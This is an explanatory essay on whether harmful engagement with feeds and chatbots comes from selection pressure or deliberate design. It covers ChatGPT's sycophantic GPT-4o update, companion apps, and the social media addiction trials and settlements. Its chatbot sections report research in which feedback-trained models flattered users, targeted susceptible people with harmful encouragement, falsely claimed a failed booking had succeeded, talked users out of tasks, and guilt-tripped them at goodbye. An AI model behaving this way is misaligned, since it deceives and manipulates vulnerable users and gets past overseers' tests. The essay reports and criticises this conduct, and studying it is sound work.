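A feed can only choose among posts that people have already made, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time, and its developer can use people's reactions to change how it writes. This kind of training meets Lewontin's condition of inheritance, because the chatbot's later replies resemble the earlier ones that people rewarded.

### How approval becomes a selection criterion

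A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a language model, software that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI then trains ChatGPT on examples of ideal answers. Next, it gives the model prompts, scores the responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

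Developers can't ask a person about every response, so they often train a *reward model* to predict what people would reward. When a new version of the chatbot is ready, OpenAI gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how they use it. User approval can therefore influence both which replies a chatbot learns to give and which versions are released. People still choose the signals and their weights, and decide what to release.

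Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, used engagement more directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on the app's conversations. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, and another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

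The table shows a 30-day test on new users, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Chai was openly trying to find captivating replies, but nobody there had to know what made them captivating. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer when they enjoy a conversation, and didn't ask whether users wished they had stopped sooner.

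Selecting for long conversations was also a fairly poor way to bring people back. More recently, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a tuned chatbot with the existing one in a three-week live test, with about 6,700 users in each group. More users of the tuned version came back, but their sessions were 19% shorter and their total time didn't change.

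### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of merit.

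Ratings could have this effect because someone who shares a business plan can reward praise immediately but may not learn for a year that the plan was bad.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and people in the A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good scores and released the update.

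The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, on 2 May, it said the launch was "the wrong call" and disclosed the testers' doubts.

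### What people at OpenAI knew

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for a *New York Times* investigation. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

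The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said that the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem informally but mentioned only tone in its official feedback.

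The people who approved the launch took a known risk if they knew about the Slack discussion. If they had heard only the vaguer warning that the model felt off, their main failure was not checking further. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Some OpenAI employees had also worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

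Premise 3 describes the choice of HH well, because OpenAI released the version that drew the strongest response. Premise 5, that nothing removes harmful variants, may still hold even though users' complaints led to HH's removal within days, because HH was easy to ridicule. For example, when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. In response to complaints, OpenAI had therefore removed the flattery that people found absurd but left a milder kind in place. The next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, but it wasn't released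 until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It's unclear from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But someone who believes a chatbot's praise has less reason to complain about it than someone testing the chatbot with a joke, so complaints are a poor safeguard for the people most at risk.

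People at OpenAI wanted users to like ChatGPT and come back to it, but nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone there wanted it to flatter people. The flattery was therefore probably unintended, although people at the company had a warning and released the update anyway.

### Targeting the users who reward it

A/B tests usually report averages, which can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 98% of users approve of 80% of replies whichever version they get. The other 2% approve of 40% of the old version's replies and 90% of the new version's, because the new one encourages their worst ideas. Overall approval rises from 79.2% to 80.2%, so the new version wins.

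In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. It identified them from clues in their background descriptions.

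In another experiment, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot learned another way of getting approval that was harder to detect. It talked people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

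Adding standard safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. The retrained models also often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company that relied on those tests could have released one of these models believing it was safe.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. The GPT-4o update about five months later provided some evidence from real users, whose ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more sycophantic. It didn't show that ChatGPT had learned to target susceptible people. OpenAI reported that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The role of memory deserves a closer look because it could supply the kind of clues that the model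 in the experiment used.

### Competing for customers and votes

OpenAI and Chai each trained chatbots on their own users' reactions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), named after Alexander's essay, used direct contests instead. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in the version shown here, also on the audience's comments.

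| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

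In five of the table's six rows, messages became more misleading, though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but fewer than one in twenty of those posts were misleading even after training.

Two results in the table also fit poorly with the idea that competition rewards deception. Llama's social media posts won more contests while becoming less misleading. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won barely more often. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about nine to thirteen, which could easily be chance.

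El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This suggests that training on simulated customers can make pitches more appealing to real ones. It doesn't show that false claims, which appeared in only a few pitches, caused the extra appeal. The experiment is better evidence that training for popularity can make a model less honest as a side effect than that dishonesty makes its pitches more appealing.

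### A month with a friendly chatbot

Praise and warmth from a chatbot might be exaggerated social cues. If wanting and liking are distinct, as Berridge argues, people could keep wanting these cues after the pleasure fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this on 2,028 British adults. They altered a language model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

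In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. But users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their mental health and social lives were no better than those of people who had talked to the cold versions.

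Developers usually collect the ratings they use for training after a single conversation. Such ratings would favour the warm versions by 11 points and miss most of the later decline.

Engagement and attachment peaked with a moderately warm version and fell with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was still somewhat less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, so developers who keep selecting for warmth may increase attachment further.

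About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But the study measured "wanting" as sadness at the end of a conversation, and people can also feel sad when something they enjoyed ends. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers also set the schedule for conversations, so the study couldn't show whether anyone would have talked for longer than they wanted to. It supports the idea that wanting and liking can separate, but it doesn't demonstrate capture.

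Surveys of people who choose to use AI companions can cover ordinary use, but they can't easily identify causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice. Among the 439 who answered the second survey, those who had used chatbots more intensively at the time of the first were now using them more for companionship. The study also links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The chatbots may have drawn these people in, or people who were becoming isolated may have turned to chatbots.

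### "Before you go"

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, which tells the app that she wants to stop. A language model played the user, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app's reply used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting that she was about to miss something.

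In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. This comes closer to showing capture than most evidence about chatbots, because the user has just said she wants to leave. The extra time may be small, though, since most people probably do little after saying goodbye.

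The audit doesn't show where these replies came from. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that firms may have built them in, because companion apps earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising when people stay. But this motive isn't evidence that anyone instructed the apps to make users feel guilty.

Training could produce the same replies. Chai's first reward model favours replies that keep the user talking. After a goodbye, "See you tomorrow" usually ends the conversation and counts as a failure, while "Before you go, I took a selfie" may get another message and count as a success. From enough examples, the reward model could learn to prefer the second reply without anyone having thought about farewells. Examples would be plentiful, because people said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of conversations in the three datasets De Freitas and colleagues checked. Irvine and colleagues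 don't report whether Chai's chatbot learned to do this.

The chatbot might also be imitating people. Characters in novels beg each other to stay, and Chai had trained its chatbot on novels. Some apps let users invent their own characters, so a user may have written a possessive one on purpose.

A firm could find out why its chatbot tries to keep users from leaving by saying goodbye to it with and without its standing instructions, and before and after training on engagement. If the behavior appeared only with the instructions, somebody probably wrote it in. If it appeared only after the training, the chatbot had learned it from users' reactions. Either way, a firm that has tested its chatbot's farewells and left them unchanged can no longer call them accidental.

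Such farewells may also be bad for business, because in the experiments they made people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. A company that selects for longer conversations would tend to keep these replies, but one that selects for users who are still using the app a month later might drop them.

### Do rules against flattery and dependence work?

When OpenAI released HH, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. This rule failed because OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies train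 models.

Some evidence suggests that later changes helped. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found large improvements in simulated crises, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots, which is the problem most relevant to capture.

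ChatGPT also now suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI could test these suggestions by showing them to a random group of users and checking whether they kept closer to their planned time than other users did. The company has estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people. This estimate doesn't show whether the changes reduced dependence without a comparable figure from before they were made.

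Outside researchers have begun to build their own tests. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage users who have withdrawn from other people and depend almost entirely on the chatbot. It focuses on extreme cases because researchers disagree about milder ones. Several studies link using companion chatbots to loneliness, but some Replika users have said that their chatbot stopped them from thinking about suicide. Because of the test's focus on extreme cases, a chatbot could do well on it and still keep millions of people talking for ten minutes longer than they meant to.

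Commercial pressure can also weaken rules that work. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

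## Whether design choices explain more than selection pressure

Somebody at OpenAI chose the target for daily users that Nick Turley's message linked to. Critics of the selection argument point to choices like this one. Their objection combines three claims:

- People at these firms aimed at capture.
- People chose the metric and could have chosen another.
- Firms under the same pressure behave differently, so the pressure doesn't explain much.

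Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a firm might freely choose watch time as its metric without wanting anybody to overuse the product.

### Sugar, slot machines and pages without an end

Howard Moskowitz, an American market researcher trained in experimental psychology, spent his career finding the recipes people like best. People like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a peak that the food industry calls the bliss point, and then like it less. Moskowitz had a panel rate many versions of a product, then fit a curve to the ratings to find the peak, which might be at a recipe nobody had tasted.

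Moskowitz aimed for the drink people liked most, but a panel that sips and rates drinks can't show whether people would find one hard to resist. He also needed the panel to tell him which version they liked most, so his method was selection, run by a person with a clear goal.

Tobacco companies are more obvious suspects for deliberate design. Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods for years, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino et al., 2023) compared tobacco-owned food brands with other brands. It counted a food as hyper-palatable if it combined certain ingredients, such as fat and salt, above set thresholds. Foods from tobacco-owned brands were more likely to exceed the thresholds for fat and salt or for carbohydrates and salt. This would be consistent with the companies applying what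 they knew about selling one addictive product to another. But they may also have bought brands that were already hyper-palatable, and the ingredients alone don't show what the companies intended.

The evidence that designers aimed at capture is stronger for slot machines. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Regular players told her that they played less to win than to stay in "the machine zone", where they stopped noticing time, money and their worries. The industry worked to increase "time on device", and designers made play faster and smoother so that nothing would interrupt it. If a designer knows that his best customers are people who can't stop, he at least foresees capture, even if he says he is giving players what they want. It is hard to see what he would do differently if he aimed at it.

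The designer Aza Raskin developed infinite scroll to save people from clicking through to the next page, and he later regretted what it had done to their habits. Autoplay also has a harmless purpose for someone who wants to watch three episodes of a series. Either feature could have been introduced without a bad motive. But once a firm has evidence that a feature captures people, the firm's reason for keeping it matters more than the inventor's reason for making it.

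### The case of K.G.M.

Court cases can show what people at a firm wrote to each other about those reasons. In early 2026 a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. took Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to trial in Los Angeles. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had spent up to 16 hours on Instagram in a day, according to DT Next. She argued that features such as infinite scroll contributed to her anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

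Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury that the companies had built addictive machines on purpose. Jurors heard that people at Meta had compared the platform's effects to gambling and pushing drugs, and that an Instagram employee had called the staff "basically pushers". A YouTube memo reportedly described "viewer addiction" as a goal. Lanier also cited an internal Meta study, Project Myst, which he said found that children who had been through adverse experiences were the most likely to become addicted to Instagram, and that their parents were powerless to stop it.

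The YouTube memo comes closest to showing an aim, if its writer meant "addiction" in the medical sense, but people in technology have also used "addictive" as a compliment. The remark about pushers shows that at least one employee saw a problem, and Project Myst, as Lanier described it, shows that Meta knew of a risk to vulnerable children. But lawyers pick the most damaging sentences from a huge number of documents, so a few quotations can't show how common such views were.

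Meta replied that K.G.M. had faced serious difficulties before she used social media. Its lawyer pointed to her family life and suggested that the apps might have given her a healthy outlet. YouTube's lawyer said that her medical records contained no mention of an addiction to YouTube, and the company argued that it isn't a social media platform, as AP (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that he wasn't trying to maximise the time people spend each month.

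In March the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their arguments later.

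### What a verdict says about intent

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, so the jury could find negligence without deciding that anyone wanted K.G.M. to become addicted, although Lanier had argued this. Some coverage, including DT Next's, described the outcome as a finding that the platforms had a design defect, which would be even weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind.

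The punitive damages imply something worse than carelessness, because California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. But the state's definition of malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the award is consistent with a firm that either aimed to addict children or knowingly put them at risk.

American law also influences which explanations a jury hears. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers had to blame the platforms' design. The judge told jurors to distinguish the way the platforms delivered content from the content itself. A plaintiff who thought competition for teenagers' time had caused her problems would have had nobody to sue. These trials' focus on design is therefore weak evidence that design matters more than selection.

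Settlements are even weaker evidence of intent, because a company facing many other cases has good reason to avoid a verdict whether or not the claims against it are true. The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. just after jury selection began, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap, the last defendant, also settled, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November, so there was no verdict. According to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Meta had recently paid two teenagers a combined $7 million and that about 9,800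 injury cases were pending against the four companies.

### Seventeen billion dollars or eighteen

Meta reached its largest settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland over states' allegations that it deliberately designed features that addict children. *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company put profit before safety and concentrated on how often and how long people used its products. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

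Reports of the total differ mainly because of Texas, which made a separate agreement worth about $1 billion.

| Who is counting | Guaranteed | Conditional | Total | Includes Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other states and territories | $12.1 billion | $5 billion | $17.1 billion | No |
| Meta | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18 billion | Yes |

The figures in the first row come from Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, and Meta's own figures come from its announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, gives both the states' $12.1 billion and Meta's $5.3 billion, but these come from different counts and shouldn't be added together. Neither total includes the $25 billion that a New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to pay. That penalty was for misleading Facebook users about matters such as data privacy, not for addictive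 design (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*).

The settlement limits how long teenagers can use the apps more than it changes the features that hold their attention. By default, they get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Autoplay and the personalised feed stay on unless the teenager or a parent turns them off. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that infinite scroll also stays.

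A payment of $17 billion over ten years averages $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) makes much the same comparison. If revenue rose and fell with the time people spent on Meta's apps, a 1% loss of time would cost the company about $2 billion a year, more than the average settlement payment. The calculation is crude, since advertisers don't pay the same for everyone's time, but it shows why a firm might fight hard over a seemingly small loss of engagement.

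### Choosing another metric

In January 2018 Facebook chose to give up some engagement by favouring posts that would start conversations between friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions", over videos and articles that people watched or read passively. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company had commercial reasons too, because people had begun posting and commenting less. But it made the change even though it had many competitors for its users' time.

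The new formula gave comments, reshares and emoji reactions far more weight than likes. In documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, Facebook's researchers warned that this rewarded outrage, because people comment on posts that make them angry. Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages to zero. The *Washington Post* reported that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were no less active on Facebook.

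This is good evidence that people choose the metric and can change it. It does little to show that they intended to promote outrage, since the 2018 change seems to have produced outrage as a side effect of rewarding conversation. But after Facebook's researchers warned the company, outrage was a known risk of keeping the weights.

Platforms can also rank by something other than engagement. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2024) gathered evidence on this from academics and people who had worked at platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, which explains why platforms do it. But platforms could improve retention further by adding other signals, such as measures of post quality or surveys about what people want to see. A firm might lose some clicks and still keep more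 of its users. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that platforms chose to disclose, and they may be more willing to disclose encouraging results.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking on X without the company's help. They used a browser extension and a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down in volunteers' feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Showing fewer of them appears to have reduced time spent on X only slightly.

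In both the Facebook change and the experiment on X, the market stayed the same while the ranking changed, and what people saw or felt changed with it. Capture was not measured in either case. The X experiment also ran through an extension on some volunteers' browsers, so it doesn't test whether X could rank everyone's feed this way for years while competing with TikTok.

### Manipulation that nobody proposed

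Defenders of the selection account can reply that a design may manipulate people even if no one suggested doing so. In *Dark Patterns*, Arvind Narayanan, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2020) trace manipulative interfaces partly to "growth hacking", the practice of running many experiments to find whatever brings in users. A firm that runs A/B tests can find a design that exploits people's weaknesses without having a theory of what those weaknesses are.

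Suppose a team is testing a page for cancelling a subscription. One designer suggests three wordings, another four layouts, and a third two button colours, all for ordinary reasons such as clarity or matching the rest of the site. That makes 24 combinations. In the version with the fewest cancellations, the pale "cancel" button sits below the edge of a phone's screen, under a bright button marked "continue". Many people press "continue" because they think it leads to the next step of cancelling. Nobody proposed hiding the cancel button, and the test measured only how many people cancelled.

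This reply works well against the claim that people set out to capture users, but poorly against the claim that they chose the metric. Someone decided to count fewer cancellations as success, when she could have measured how many people who wanted to cancel managed to do so. The team could also have looked at the winning page before launching it.

An A/B test also can't select a version that nobody included. If the firm forbids designers from hiding the cancel button, every page in the test will show it clearly. Selection pressure would still favour whichever page loses the fewest customers, but the rule limits how much harm this can do.

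### Firms under the same pressure

If competition dictated design, firms in the same market should end up with similar products. Tobacco-owned foods differed from rivals sold on the same shelves, which suggests that owners mattered. But the difference didn't last. Fazzino and colleagues found that by 2018, hyper-palatable foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had ever owned the brand. Rivals may have copied what sold, or may have reached similar recipes through their own taste tests. Similarly, after TikTok succeeded with short videos, Instagram introduced Reels and YouTube introduced Shorts.

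Firms that earn their money differently may have more lasting reasons to differ. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a free platform that sells attention and a rival that charges a fee and avoids addictive design. A share κ of people use the free platform more as it becomes more addictive, while everyone else likes it less. If both platforms have equally good content, the free one's share of users is

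κ + *p*/(δ*a*),

where *p* is the rival's fee, *a* is how addictive the free platform is, and δ is how strongly people react to addictive design.

The rival therefore earns most by charging *p* = δ*a*(1 − κ)/2, as long as the content is worth that much to users. It then gets (1 − κ)/2 of all users, or half of those who dislike addictive design. If κ is 0.4, the rival gets 30% of users and the addictive platform gets 70%. Making the free platform more addictive lets the rival charge more but doesn't change how many users it gets.

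A firm can therefore abstain and survive in this model, though with fewer users. Bhargava finds that abstaining firms have a much harder time when people want to use the same network as everyone else. If a fee-based network had 30% of a school's pupils, most of their friends would be elsewhere, and some of the 30% would probably leave too. Firms under the same pressure can behave differently, but where network effects are strong, few people may be using the firms that abstain.

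### Does Meta's condition show competitive pressure?

According to Meta (2026), it will pay the states the last $5.3 billion only if its rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. Half depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) also lists Snap among the companies that would have to adopt the measures, though only the larger platforms would have to make comparable payments.

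Meta's own restrictions would then tighten as well. The night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would become one hour per app. That would halve the time available to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who splits her time evenly between Instagram and Facebook could still spend two hours a day on them.

Meta's stated reason is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". This fits the model in which platforms take attention from each other, and the experiment in which people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps. Calvert (2026) likewise notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that matching limits would reduce any competitive disadvantage to Meta.

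Concern about losing users doesn't explain the whole condition, though. If YouTube and TikTok adopted the same limits, Meta would be protected from losing teenagers to them even if they didn't also pay billions of dollars. The payment requirement also ensures that either Meta keeps $5.3 billion or each of its two main rivals pays as much as Meta does. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the arrangement a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and knows of no precedent for it.

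TikTok's settlement with Alabama shows that a conditional payment can have nothing to do with rivals. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok, according to Keller. TikTok seems to be paying Alabama to help end its legal troubles.

Meta also accepted the two-hour limit and the midnight block whatever its rivals do, so competition evidently didn't prevent restraint once a trial had made the alternative expensive. The condition is fair evidence that Meta expects to lose teenagers' time if it acts alone, but little evidence of why it built the features. The states may soon make the question less important by applying similar rules to everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called this "an industry-wide problem" in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), and Connecticut's attorney general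 named TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube among the next targets (Schatz, *Connecticut AG*).

### Changing one thing at a time

Two comparisons would help separate the effects of design from those of selection pressure. One changes the design within the same market, and the other changes the market but keeps the design. The table gives invented figures for the minutes a day a user spends on a feed contrary to her considered judgement.

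| Market | Feed ranked by engagement | Feed ranked partly by surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | 30 | 12 |
| Few rivals | 24 | 10 |

With many rivals, changing the ranking saves her 18 minutes. Reducing the number of rivals while keeping the engagement ranking saves her only 6, so design seems to matter three times as much as competition.

But competition may also affect which ranking a firm chooses. Suppose 90% of feeds are ranked by engagement when there are many rivals, and only 50% when there are few. The average loss is then 28.2 minutes with many rivals and 17 with few, a difference of 11.2. Half of that difference comes from more firms choosing the other ranking when rivals are few. Competitive pressure works partly through design choices, so evidence that a design choice mattered doesn't show that pressure was unimportant. We also need to ask whether firms would have made the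 better choice, and kept to it, under competitive pressure.

A similar problem affects attempts to separate design from content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes an imaginary Instagram with all its present features but only videos of paint drying. It argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the features do nothing without the content. That is true, but gripping videos might also hold people for less time if each one ended with a blank screen and a button. When an effect depends on two causes together, removing either one can remove most of it, so it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

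The two comparisons give different answers for slot machines, processed food and Facebook's angry reactions.

Design choices seem to explain most of how long people play slot machines. If a casino installed slower machines that paused every half hour, its regulars would probably play for less time, even if its competitors remained. A casino with fast machines and no competitors would still earn more from every extra hour of play, so it would have little reason to change them. This comparison counts only competition between casinos as selection pressure. A monopoly's owners would still want profit, which presumably explains why the designers were hired at all.

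For processed food, the answer depends on the period. When tobacco companies owned food brands, different owners in the same market sold different products, which suggests that design choices mattered. But other firms were also selecting for what sold, so supermarkets in 2018 might have stocked much the same food even if tobacco companies had never bought a brand. Competition, or at least a selection criterion that the whole industry shared, better explains why hyper-palatable food became so common. However, nobody can test what would have happened without Philip Morris, and other firms may have copied its recipes.

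When Facebook changed the weight of one emoji in its feed formula, people saw less disturbing content even though its competitors hadn't changed. Design therefore explains much of that harm. Competition didn't force Facebook to keep the weight, since activity held up without it. The effect of competition is harder to test, because Facebook has never run its feed without rivals. Selection still explains which posts filled the feed, which the designers' choice does not. The formula could reward an infuriating post about a school board without anyone at Facebook picking it out.

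The evidence from OpenAI's flattering update is also mixed. The company withdrew the update within days, while facing the same competition that it later blamed for pushing it toward flattery.

### Explanation and responsibility

A manager who launches an addictive feature may say that a rival would have launched it anyway. If he is right, his decision explains little of the time people lose, because they would have lost it on the rival's app. He is still responsible for what he launched. Likewise, the farmer who disconnects his filter is responsible even if the lake would have been polluted anyway, though he can fairly ask why nobody made the other farmers use theirs.

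A person's choices can also explain much of an outcome without that person deserving much blame. Raskin's infinite scroll may account for many hours lost to scrolling, but it would be harsh to blame him for what other firms did with it after its effects became clear. The people who kept it on children's feeds after reading research like Project Myst would deserve much more blame, even if they had never designed anything.

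The jury in K.G.M.'s case assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. These percentages divide fault between the two defendants, so they don't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her depression. The jury had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and it could find this while believing what Meta said about her family.
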